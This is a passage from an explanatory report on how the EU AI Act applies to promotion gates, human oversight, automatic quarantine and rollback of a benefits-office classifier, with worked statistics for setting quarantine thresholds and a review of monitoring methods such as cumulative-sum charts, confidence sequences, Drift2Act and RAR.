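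The first argument on Dussert's side is that Article 14 has the provider build oversight measures into the system before release, or specify before release which measures the deployer should carry out. Someone has to check that the stop button works before applicants depend on it, and the promotion gate is the obvious place to do so. The gate therefore provides useful evidence for Article 14, but the approval itself is not a form of oversight.

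A better argument is that the Act regulates AI systems, and a model is only one part of a system. The benefits office has been sorting applications by machine since version 1, so when the head of claims refuses version 8, she makes a decision about a system already in use, and may protect applicants by doing so. This argument could work for updates, but not for a first release. Even for an update, her refusal only prevents a change to the running system. That is valuable, but she has not monitored, overridden or stopped the system.

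The case against treating the promotion gate as Article 14 oversight is stronger. The gate belongs mainly under Articles 9 and 17, and it supports Article 14 to the extent that the approver checks the oversight measures. Other human decisions in the cycle fit Article 14 better. In a canary release, the candidate model sorts real applications, so a person who watches it and can stop it is overseeing a system in use. The decision to release a model from quarantine is also closer to Article 14 than the original approval was, because the reviewer can examine the model's actual mistakes and decide to keep it out of use.

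### Does quarantine count if no person triggers it?

Automatic quarantine has the opposite problem. It acts on a system in use, but the software does it alone, and Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons". The phrase about a stop button "or a similar procedure" doesn't seem to cover an automatic stop, because it is in a list of things that people must be able to do. If a low score is the only way to trigger quarantine, a clerk who notices strange results while the score still looks fine can't stop the model. Quarantine would still be a good safety device, but the office would have a gap in its human oversight.

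The office can easily close this gap by building one function that takes a model out of service. Both the monitoring software and authorised staff should be able to use it, and a person should be notified whenever the software does, so that a person can decide what happens next. Quarantine would then support Article 14 even when software acts first. The draft oversight standard has headings on reaction time and on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so it evidently covers cases in which people are too slow. In such cases, an automatic stop that notifies a person at once may be the best measure available.

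The halt also has to leave the system "in a safe state", a term that Article 14 does not define. Stopping an industrial robot usually makes it safer, but stopping the benefits classifier can leave applicants waiting for money. A quarantine with no fallback might therefore fail this requirement even though it stops the model.

Automatic quarantine fits more easily under Article 9, which requires providers to adopt control measures, where appropriate, for risks they cannot eliminate by design. The article does not require a person to operate these measures.

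### Robustness and the accuracy that the provider declares

GovLLM lists robustness as an Article 9 criterion, but the Act deals with it in Article 15. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The September fault in the online form is an example. The article includes backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to achieve robustness, so quarantine with a working fallback also fits Article 15.

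GovLLM's labelling mistake does not change any score. It could still mislead an organisation that sorted its compliance records by the labels, because Article 15 also covers matters that a general risk file might miss, such as inputs designed to make a model err, tampering with training data, and feedback loops in systems that continue to learn.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the article's rules on robustness and cybersecurity. The article also sets no minimum accuracy and leaves methods of measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. But it obliges the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. The declared figure is a sensible reference point for an organisation's quarantine threshold. If a vendor declares 93% and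 the office's audits find 85%, the system no longer performs as declared, and the vendor has good reason to suspect that the system no longer complies with the Act.

### What must happen when a score falls

The provider needs data to notice such a fall. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires a monitoring system that actively and systematically collects performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, in enough detail to evaluate whether the AI system still complies. The provider must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The article does not set a metric, a sample size or a maximum delay, so an office that audits applications six weeks late could be systematic but still too slow to prevent harm. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for the plan, only three months before the Annex III rules apply.

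Article 20 of the AI Act requires a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Quarantine is one way to disable a system, and rollback may be a way to correct it. The article does not require automation, but a provider whose software records a serious failure will find it hard to argue that it acted immediately if it waited over a weekend to respond.

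If the office sets its quarantine threshold at the exact level below which it considers the classifier non-compliant, every crossing looks like written evidence of a breach, even a false alarm caused by chance. The office would do better to set the threshold somewhat higher and record why, so that a crossing starts an investigation while the classifier is still likely to comply.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, in wording from May 2026, before the amendment, requires deployers to monitor the system in line with its instructions. If they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, without undue delay. An office that has bought a classifier therefore can't leave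 it running while the vendor investigates such a risk. Some falls in accuracy will not reach this level, for example if the classifier sends caseworkers slightly too many simple applications, so a quarantine threshold may well trigger before the law requires suspension.

Article 26 is also relevant to the clerk who notices a problem before it shows in the score. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If she is the assigned overseer, a rule requiring a manager's agreement before she can act would be hard to defend. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. The office designed the form that caused the September fault, so it would bear some responsibility even if a vendor had built the classifier.

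The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If GovLLM's scores count as such logs, the deployer would also have to keep a copy outside GovLLM's seven-day store.

Neither Article 20 nor Article 26 contains a test for putting a suspended system back into use. Operators would therefore have to write their own rule for when a model may leave quarantine, which GovLLM also leaves to them.

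Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must also report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The report is due within 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* gives a limit of two days for widespread infringements and for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the facts are incomplete, the provider can send a partial report first.

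After the report, the provider must investigate, but it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause unless it has informed the authorities first. The restriction applies to the investigation, so it gives no reason to keep a dangerous model running. Investigators can still examine version 8 if the office moves traffic to version 7 and leaves version 8 untouched, but they may not be able to if an engineer repairs version 8 in place and overwrites the old files. Engineers should therefore build quarantine and rollback so that the office preserves the model along with its code, input definitions, prompts and logs before anybody tries a fix.

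### When an update needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider carries out a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III systems, including those for public services, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. CERRE sets out the definition in Article 3(23), under which a change made after release is substantial if

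- the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it, and
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or changes the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Retraining can easily affect compliance, because it changes the model's error rates for different groups of applicants. Version 8 might therefore need a new assessment, unless the initial one covered planned annual retraining on applications of the same kind, with stated tests and limits.

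Article 43(4) confirms that changes the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such systems as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. Version 8 does not adapt this way, because engineers train it, freeze it and put it through a gate. Its provider would have to rely on the general definition of a substantial modification, which excludes foreseen or planned changes without mentioning learning. CERRE reads the law that way in its example of a hospital supplier that recalibrates a surgical risk model under a change plan it had declared beforehand. The reading is sensible, but a provider should check it against the amended text, since the Commission's page for Article 43 carries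 a notice that it does not yet show the changes made by the Omnibus.

The US regulator already accepts plans of this kind for medical devices. A useful plan has to be specific, because an approver can't check a candidate against a statement like "We may improve the model from time to time." The benefits office could plan to retrain once a year on the previous twelve months of applications, keep the same list of inputs, and accept a candidate only if accuracy is at least 92% overall and 90% for each age group. A promotion gate is a good way to enforce such a plan, since it would approve candidates within those limits and send any others for a new assessment.

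CERRE tests the definition on a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. CERRE gives no firm answer for three other changes, because the answer depends on what the first assessment covered. The retailer might retrain the software on the latest year's applications, slightly altering results between demographic groups, or lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying language model.

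CERRE lists safety thresholds, output filters and human oversight arrangements among the things that may affect compliance if changed. Lowering the quarantine threshold from 90% to 80% could be a substantial modification even though the model stays the same, so changes to the controls should also go through the promotion gate.

A planned update to one system can also make another perform worse. In CERRE's hospital example, a system that monitors patients after surgery sets its alarm levels using the risk class from the recalibrated model. The update makes that model more accurate but may make the monitoring system worse, even though nobody has changed the monitoring system. A gate that tested only the updated model would miss this. Article 72 requires monitoring to cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant, but the definition of a substantial modification applies to one system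 at a time.

A long series of small updates poses a similar difficulty, since each may be minor even though version 20 has little in common with version 1. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodically reassessing the accumulated changes, and weigh the benefit against the extra work. It generally wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that outcome, supported or gave input to the series that contains the report, though CERRE states that its work is academically independent.

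A 5% canary release would have version 8 sort 100 real applications a day. CERRE notes that testing an update inside an existing service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment and the modification is substantial, the provider would need the new assessment before the canary starts, when it has the least evidence. Article 60 also allows high-risk systems to be tested in real conditions, but it requires a test plan, registration, supervision by the authorities and the informed consent of the people affected. An office that had to ask for consent could no longer assign applicants to the canary at random without telling them. A shadow run is less likely to cause these problems because nobody acts on its outputs. However, the Act's exemption for testing before release excludes "testing in real-world conditions", and it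 isn't settled whether testing on copies of live applications counts.

### Could a rollback be a substantial modification?

The definition does not exempt a change back to an older version. If the office planned the update to version 8 and stated in the initial assessment that it might return to version 7, the rollback is also a planned change and requires no new assessment.

The position is less clear if nobody planned for the rollback. Even a rollback that restores good performance may count as a substantial modification, because the definition refers to changes that affect compliance, and an improvement arguably affects it too. If version 8 was itself a substantial modification, Recital 128 treats it as a new AI system with its own assessment. The office could then argue that it is going back to version 7, which has already been assessed. That argument holds only while version 7 runs as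 it did when the provider assessed it. If engineers connect the old model to the new form, or give it the six household-size bands of version 8, they create a combination that nobody has assessed.

The office should include rollback in the first assessment, with a list of the versions that may return and the input definitions each one needs. It should remove a version from the list when a change in the law or the data makes that version's old test results unreliable. Switching to caseworkers is simpler because no AI system sorts the applications, but the office might still have to show that the caseworkers can cope.

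### Standards and guidelines in December 2026

A high-risk AI system that conforms to a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. As of October 2026, according to the European Parliament, only one such standard existed for high-risk AI. That standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduces it as the first standard in support of the Act, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) connects it with Article 17. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. A provider can now follow this standard when setting the procedures and responsibilities behind its promotion gate. The standards on risk management and human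 oversight are still drafts.

Human oversight has moved from the draft standard prEN 18229-1 to prEN 18229-3, so an organisation that still cites prEN 18229-1 as its guide to Article 14 is using the wrong document. The May 2026 draft of the risk-management standard still refers to prEN 18229-1 by a title that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. But the version that CEN-CENELEC put out for comment that month, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has only logging in its title. A listing by ISS (2026), Serbia's standards institute, shows prEN 18229-3 as a new project in March 2026, when it also included transparency. The August draft of prEN 18229-3 is titled "Human oversight", and DIN took public comments on it until 7 October.

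The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the draft of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations will follow. The AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE wrote in June, and no draft appears to have come out since. The European Commission announced draft guidance on incident reports on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the deadline in Article 73 (*AI Act*, 2025). Organisations that design their gates now will have to decide for themselves what counts as a routine update, and record their reasons in case the guidelines define it differently.

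### Each part of the two controls, by article

| Part of the controls | Main articles | Who is responsible | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and thresholds before release | 9, 15 | Provider | The meaning of "probabilistic", and how good is good enough |
| A person's approval of a candidate | 9, 17 | Provider | Whether a person has to approve each version |
| Means for people to monitor, override and stop | 14, 26 | Provider designs them; deployer assigns the staff | What a "safe state" is |
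| Canary release | 43, 60 | Provider | Whether it is a test or a deployment |
| Planned updates | 3(23), 43(4) | Provider, or whoever makes the change and so becomes the provider | How detailed the plan must be, and how far it protects models that do not learn in use |
| Scores after release | 72, 26 | Provider; deployer monitors its own use | The metric, the sample size and the longest acceptable delay |
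| Automatic quarantine | 9, 15, 20, 26 | Provider disables; deployer suspends use | Which score gives "reason to consider" that something is wrong, and whether an automatic stop can count towards Article 14 |
| Fallback | 14, 15 | Provider plans it; deployer often has to run it | Which fallback is adequate |
| Rollback | 20, 3(23) | Provider | Whether an unplanned return to an old version needs a new assessment |
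| Diagnosis after a serious incident | 73 | Provider | Which alterations could affect later findings |
| Return from quarantine | 9, 20, 26 | Provider and deployer | What evidence is enough to resume |

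## Setting the threshold: false alarms against slow detection

The AI Act does not set the score at which a model has to leave service, so the benefits office must choose its own quarantine threshold. If the threshold is too high, random variation in the score will take a working classifier out of service, and if it is too low, a failing classifier will go on sorting applications. Some monitoring rules have a proven limit on *false alarms*, which are alarms raised when the model has not become worse. Fewer have a proven limit on *detection delay*, the time between a real fall in quality and the alarm.

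### A 90% model and an 85% threshold

Suppose caseworkers re-sort a random sample of the classifier's applications every day and are always right. The classifier agrees with them on 90% of the sample on average, and the software quarantines it on any day when agreement is below 85%. If a judge model did the checking instead, its mistakes would make any fall in the classifier's accuracy look smaller.

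If the checks are independent, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k failures in n checks is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where p is the true failure rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k checks out of n. With 100 checks a day, quarantine takes at least 16 failures, and a healthy classifier averages 10. Adding up P(k) from 16 to 100 gives a 3.99% chance of a false quarantine each day. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0399)³⁰, or 71%. With 400 checks a day, quarantine takes 61 failures against an average of 40. The chance is then 0.063% a day and 1.9% over 30 days.

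Now suppose the true pass rate falls to 80%. With 100 checks a day, quarantine has an 87% chance of triggering each day, so the expected delay is 1/0.87, or 1.15 days. With 400 checks, the expected delay is 1.01 days. The larger sample gives fewer false alarms and faster detection, but the office's caseworkers can sort only 600 applications a day by hand, and 400 checks would use two-thirds of that capacity.

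The office could instead keep 100 checks and lower the threshold to 80%. That cuts false quarantines almost as much, but smaller falls take much longer to detect.

| Rule | At least one false quarantine in 30 days | Average days to detect a fall to 80% | Average days to detect a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 85% of 100 checks | 71% | 1.15 | 2.3 |
| Below 85% of 400 checks | 1.9% | 1.01 | 2.1 |
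| Below 80% of 100 checks | 2.4% | 2.3 | 15 |
| Cumulative sum of 100 checks a day (explained below) | 0.6% | 2.2 | 11 |

These figures are too optimistic if the true pass rate varies from day to day, perhaps because Mondays bring harder forms. With 400 checks, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the true rate also varies by about 2 points, the combined standard deviation is 2.5 points (the square root of 1.5² + 2²). A score of 85% is then two standard deviations below the average, and the chance of a false quarantine within 30 days rises from 1.9% to roughly 45%. The office should check how much its scores varied in ordinary weeks before it relies on the binomial formula.

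### Why daily checks break an ordinary test

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the office runs it once, with a sample size fixed in advance. If the office runs a fresh test every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Pooling all results since release and retesting as the pool grows does not solve the problem, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) applied a standard test with a 10% error rate to simulated draws from a source with a known average. The false-alarm rate stayed within 10% for a single test but soon exceeded it when the test was repeated as the data grew to 1,000 draws. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) simulated a model whose quality stayed at 90% throughout,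 and repeated uncorrected t-tests still raised an alarm in about 80% of the runs.

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm among the daily tests. To keep the total at 5% over 30 days, the office can allow 0.17% a day. With 100 checks a day, the highest threshold that meets this limit is the 80% in the table. Keeping the total at 5% for a whole year lowers the threshold to 78%, so a longer guarantee makes the rule slower to detect a fall. The rule also misses evidence that builds up over several days, because it judges each day separately. A healthy classifier would be very unlikely to have 18 failures on each of five consecutive days, but the rule would not raise an alarm.

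### Adding up small excesses

A *cumulative-sum chart*, a method from 1950s factory inspection, carries evidence over from one day to the next. If Fₜ is the number of failures on day t, the office calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Fₜ − 15)

and starts from zero. The 15 is halfway between the 10 failures of a healthy classifier and the 20 that the office wants to catch. On a typical good day the sum would lose 5, but it stops at zero, so a long good spell does not build up credit that could hide a later fall. After a fall to 80%, it gains about 5 a day.

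Suppose the software quarantines the classifier when the sum reaches 8. Three days with 18, 18 and 17 failures bring the sum to 3, 6 and 8, although none of those days would trigger the 80% threshold. The chart does better than that threshold on all three measures in the table, with the same 100 checks. But the office has to specify the healthy and unhealthy failure rates in advance, and the 0.6% figure is correct only if the healthy rate is 10%.

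Heinrichs tests a version that learns the healthy level from the first n results. It compares the sum of the next k results with what that level predicts:

Γ(n, k) = (k/n) × (sum of the first n results) − (sum of the next k results)

This version of the test raises an alarm when √n × |Γ(n, k)| / (n + k), divided by the estimated standard deviation, exceeds a fixed limit. It kept false alarms below 5% in the simulations. However, it tests for any change, so with enough data it would quarantine a classifier for falling from 90% to 89.9%.

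### Bounds that hold at every look

A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds on the true failure rate, updated as results arrive, with a fixed probability that all the bounds are right. One way to construct it is to bet against a claim, such as that the classifier fails at most 15% of checks. The office starts with an imaginary pot of 1 and multiplies it by 1.333 after each failed check and by 0.941 after each passed one. If the failure rate is exactly 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.333 + 0.85 × 0.941 = 1, so the pot doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the pot has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The office can therefore look at the pot after every check for years and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true failure rate is 20%, the pot reaches 20 after about 340 checks on average, which takes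 three to four days at 100 checks a day.

In general, the pot after t checks is

Kₜ(m) = the product, over all checks i up to t, of 1 + λᵢ × (Zᵢ − m)

where Zᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, m is the failure rate being tested, and λᵢ is the size of the bet, fixed before check i. At an error rate of δ, the lower bound on the true failure rate is the smallest m for which the pot has stayed below 1/δ.

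A cruder bound has a closed formula. It gives sample size n a share 6δ/(π²n²) of the permitted error, and these shares add up to δ. After n checks, the true failure rate is then at least

observed rate − √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n )

With δ at 5%, this bound needs about 4,000 checks to establish that a classifier failing 20% of the time has a failure rate above 15%. At 100 checks a day, that takes about 40 days, so the choice of bound can matter more than the choice of threshold.

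Podkopaev and Ramdas turn such bounds into an alarm. Before release, they calculate an upper bound U on the model's failure rate from a labelled test set. After release, they update a lower bound Lₜ on its failure rate in use. The alarm sounds when

Lₜ > U + ε

where ε is the rise that the operator will tolerate. The proof is short. If the true rise is within ε, the alarm can sound only if U is too low or some Lₜ is too high. The probabilities of these two errors are at most δ_S and δ_T, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

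The method requires true verdicts, which may arrive late, and a loss with a fixed range, such as 0 for right and 1 for wrong. The checks must be independent, but the inputs may drift in any way. Betting bounds assume that the failure rate stays the same after release. If the rate changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a bound that keeps the difference between the observed and true averages below u(Vₜ)/t. Vₜ is the sum of the squared differences between each result and the average of earlier ones, and the function u is computed numerically.

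The quality of the test before release also affects how quickly the alarm can sound. If the classifier failed 10% of 1,000 test cases, Hoeffding's bound with δ_S at 2.5% adds a margin of 4.3 points, which puts U at 14.3%. A tolerance of 5 points then sets the alarm line at 19.3%, and a real rise in the failure rate to 20% barely crosses it. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation, tighter bounds reduced the margin for 1,000 cases to about 2.5 points.

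A larger problem is that the method tracks the *running risk*, the average failure rate since release, which responds slowly when the failure rate changes. If the classifier passes 90% of checks for 200 days and then falls to 80%, the running failure rate needs another 200 days to reach 15%. One remedy is to start a new test every day and stop at the first alarm from any of them. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ days between false alarms, instead of a small chance of ever raising one. With δ at 5%, that is only 20 days, so the office would need δ at 0.1% to guarantee an average of 1,000. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also presents a method for detecting when a change occurs, but its expected delay is longer for smaller falls in the pass rate, and no choice of threshold makes small falls quick to detect.

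### Tolerance and noise

The 85% threshold in the example does two jobs at once. It allows for chance, and it implies that a fall of less than 5 points is acceptable. Heinrichs separates the two. His scheme raises an alarm when

|estimated quality − baseline| > Δ + margin for noise

The operator chooses Δ, the largest deviation that does not matter, and the scheme calculates the margin from the data. It estimates quality at each moment by fitting a line through nearby results. Its margin is

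(q + ℓ²) × σ × c / (ℓ × √(nh))

where n is the number of results per period, h is the width of the smoothing window, σ measures the noise and c depends on how the smoothing weights nearby results. The term q comes from the permitted error rate α, and ℓ grows slowly as the window narrows or the monitoring period lengthens. The estimate of σ allows for results that influence one another, which the binomial calculation does not.

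Heinrichs proves that, as n grows, the probability of any alarm during the whole monitoring period approaches a value no higher than α if quality never deviates by more than Δ, and approaches 1 if it does at some point. Neither result limits the delay before an alarm. Both results require that quality changes smoothly, that the noise behaves the same way throughout, and that results far apart in time are nearly independent. A sudden fault like the one in the online form violates the smoothness assumption, although the scheme still worked when Heinrichs simulated an abrupt drop.

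The operator must fix the length of the scheme's monitoring period in advance, because an endless period would need a margin that grows over time, making the scheme less sensitive. The smoothing formula uses results from before and after each moment, so the estimate for today improves only as later results come in. The scheme also reacts to improvements, which may deserve an investigation but not a quarantine. In experiments with trained classifiers, a t-test with a Bonferroni-style correction did about as well, so an office without a statistician could reasonably start with that test.

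A tolerance also helps avoid alarms over harmless changes in the inputs, like the factory closure. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. With a tolerance of 10%, the only distortion that consistently raised the alarm was shifting the digits horizontally or vertically, which looks like the mildest one to a human eye.

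### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to monitor a failure rate that may change repeatedly, and limits false alarms without requiring an ever larger sample. Because the method makes few assumptions about future changes, it can guarantee little about how the model will perform next.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the number of human checks. A second model labels the cases that nobody has checked, and the human checks correct its bias. Suppose the second model finds errors in 6% of 1,900 unchecked applications. Caseworkers and the second model both check another 100, where the caseworkers find 12 errors and the model finds 7. The estimated failure rate is 6 + 12 − 7 = 11%. The estimate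 is right on average however bad the second model is, and the limit on false alarms still holds. A bad second model makes the estimate noisier, so the method adjusts how much weight to give it, using past data only. Zhang and colleagues also apply the method to language models graded by a judge model, which gives GovLLM another way to correct its judges. However, the method tracks the average since release, so a late fall in performance takes just as long to show.

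These methods keep a model in service until the data show that it is bad. Drift2Act, which Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe, keeps it in service only while the data show that it is good. At each step t, the software draws a random sample of nₜ recent cases, obtains the right answers and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate:

Uₜ = observed rate + √( ln(π²nₜ² / 6δₜ) / 2nₜ ), with δₜ = 6δ/(π²t²)

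If Uₜ is at or below the limit τ, the model keeps running. Otherwise the software hands cases to a fallback, such as human review, and schedules a rollback or retraining. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, Uₜ is never below the true failure rate of the sampled period, so the model never runs while that rate is above τ. The proof requires every case in the period to have the same chance of selection, so it would not hold if staff checked only the applications that looked odd. Because labels arrive late, the bound describes the recent past.

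This guarantee limits missed failures but not false quarantines. With τ at 20% and δ at 5%, a classifier that fails 10% of its checks needs about 880 labelled cases to stay in service at the first step, and about 1,630 by step 1,000 because δₜ keeps shrinking. An office with 100 checks per step would quarantine a healthy classifier immediately.

In Lamaakal and colleagues' test on tissue images from different hospitals, a system that only raised alarms spent 46 steps above the risk limit. Their controller spent 7 steps above it without the bound and none with it. On a stream of photographs and drawings, the alarm-only system spent 63 steps above the limit, and the controller spent 11 without the bound and 1 with it. Detection on the hospital images took the controller 20 steps and the alarm-only system 22, so most of the benefit came from acting on the alarm. The controller's total cost on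 the hospital images was 24.6 units, enough for 492 labels at the stated cost per label. The formula above requires more labels than that, so the total probably leaves out some labels, or the experiment used a tighter bound.

### Small groups and slow declines

Suppose self-employed people make up 5% of applicants, and the classifier starts to get all of their applications wrong. If it still sorts 90% of the others correctly, its overall pass rate is 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%. The 85% threshold allows this even if the office checks all 2,000 applications every day.

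The office therefore needs a separate score for each group that matters. A random sample of 100 would contain only about five self-employed applicants, so the office should draw a fixed number from each group. Lamaakal and colleagues' proof still holds if the sampling is random within each group. But if ten independent groups each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a month, the chance of at least one is 40%. The office can divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the groups and accept slower detection, or quarantine the classifier only for the affected group and send that group's applications to caseworkers.

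Automatic quarantine also depends on choosing which groups to watch. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who run models in production, and found that teams often discover only after release which groups a model handles poorly. One engineer sorted cases by the size of the model's error and built a test set from each weak group. At another company, three people reviewed a queue of failed predictions once a week, and analysts then collected more cases similar to those failures.

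A fixed threshold can also miss a slow decline. If the pass rate loses a tenth of a point a week, it takes 50 weeks to fall from 90% to 85%. At 86%, the classifier missorts 80 more applications a day than at release. Software that compares each week with the week before would detect almost no change, so the baseline should stay at the level the head of claims approved. Podkopaev and Ramdas found a related weakness in tests for any departure from a stable stream of data. After a while the changed data become the norm, and the evidence of a change can shrink.

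It helps to add a second, 30-day window. At 100 checks a day, it contains 3,000 checks, and the standard error of their average is about 0.55 percentage points. The office could keep the daily rule for sudden falls and have a person investigate whenever the 30-day average drops below 88%, which is more than three standard errors below 90%.

### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

Suppose the true pass rate settles at exactly 85%, and a shadow run supplies 100 checks a day while the classifier is in quarantine. If the software quarantines the classifier whenever the day's measured pass rate is below 85% and restores it whenever the rate is 85% or above, the classifier will change state about 14 times in 30 days. Each change sends applications to caseworkers or takes them away, although the classifier itself has not changed.

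A higher exit threshold reduces the switching. If the classifier leaves quarantine only after a day when it scores at least 90%, it changes state about five times in 30 days. If it must score that high three days in a row, it will almost never leave while its true rate is 85%. But a healthy classifier with a true rate of 90% that entered by mistake would then wait about ten days on average. The office can shorten that wait by checking more cases during quarantine.

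Drift2Act uses *cooldowns*, minimum times between one rollback or retraining and the next. A cooldown limits how often the system changes, but it doesn't show that the model has recovered. In the benefits office, a person decides on every release from quarantine, so reaching the exit threshold should only put the classifier on a list for the head of claims to review.

### Alert fatigue

The rule with 100 checks and an 85% threshold would produce about 15 false alarms a year. If the classifier fails once a year, an engineer who investigates every alarm will find no fault in about 15 out of 16.

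Engineers in the study by Shankar and colleagues said that many teams set alerts on every input and output column of a model. If each of 50 independent columns has a 1% daily chance of a false alert, at least one false alert will occur on about 40% of days. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and said that people typically ignored most alerts. Some teams silenced alerts, which could hide real drops in performance. New staff at one company dreaded their first week on call so much that the company assigned two people to each shift.

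None of the engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study had solved the problem of setting alerts. One said that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the limits that trigger an alert. The study was small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, so it cannot show how common the problem is. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry sources and found that the literature often overlooks the difficulties of people who run these systems.

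The office can reserve automatic quarantine for a few scores that measure harm to applicants, and list changes in individual columns in a daily report. It should also record what engineers find after each alarm, to check whether the real false-alarm rate matches the calculated one. A quarantine is harder to ignore than an email, but after several false ones an engineer may lower the threshold or switch the rule off. When that change goes through the promotion gate, the alarm record should be part of the evidence.

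## Retrain, alert or roll back: an experiment on 13 data streams

When an alarm sounds, the benefits office must choose whether to retrain the classifier, alert an engineer and keep watching, or return to an earlier version. Sadeghian and colleagues wrote software called RAR (retrain, alert, rollback) that makes this choice by fixed rules, and compared it with six simpler policies. They expected RAR to do best on most of their data, but it did not. When retraining took few resources, policies that retrained often and released each new model at once did better. RAR beat all three of the most basic policies only on some of the data, when retraining took a lot of resources.

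### Three conditions and a two-stage canary

RAR leaves the incumbent in service while a drift detector monitors its errors. It trains a candidate only if three conditions hold:

- The detector has signalled a change.
- At least 70% of the cases in a training window have their right answers. The window starts at the estimated moment of change and covers up to 2,700 cases.
- The incumbent's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 points since before the change.

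If the detector signals but another condition fails, RAR sends an alert and keeps the incumbent running. The second condition prevents RAR from training on only a few cases. The third prevents it from retraining in response to a harmless change, such as the factory closure.

Each candidate then goes through a two-stage canary. In the first stage, it handles a fifth of the cases until the correct answers are known for 300 of them. In the second, it handles every case until the correct answers are known for 600, while the incumbent scores the same cases in the background. Only the first stage fits Google's definition of canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment, because the second exposes everyone to a model that has not yet passed.

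To decide on promotion, RAR counts only the cases that exactly one of the two models got right. If the candidate alone was right a times and the incumbent alone b times, RAR calculates

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

and promotes the candidate if z is at least 1. With a = 40 and b = 30, z is 1.2 and the candidate goes into production. With 36 and 30, z is 0.7 and the incumbent stays. This is a fairly low bar, since a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would clear it about 16% of the time. No person takes part in the decision.

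### Rollback by cause, and the hold that follows

During either canary stage, RAR returns all traffic to the incumbent for any of three causes:

- The candidate's accuracy is more than 3 points below the incumbent's.
- The inputs look corrupted over several checks in a row. For example, a field has too many blanks, stays stuck on one value, or has an average far from its usual level.
- The candidate does worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. This catches a broken candidate even when drift has made the incumbent just as bad.

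The cause also determines how long retraining is blocked afterwards. After poor quality, the block lasts 1,500 cases unless a severe decline lifts it early. After corrupted inputs, it lasts up to 5,000 cases but ends sooner if 200 in a row look clean. Sadeghian and colleagues separate the two because a short wait lets the system retrain on data that is still broken, while a long one can leave it unable to respond when real drift follows soon after the fault.

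RAR can roll back only during a canary. In September the faulty online form broke version 8 long after its promotion, so RAR would have sent alerts but let version 8 keep sorting applications. The experiment tests a promotion gate and rollback but not quarantine, because RAR cannot take a promoted model out of service and has no fallback other than the incumbent.

### Two clocks

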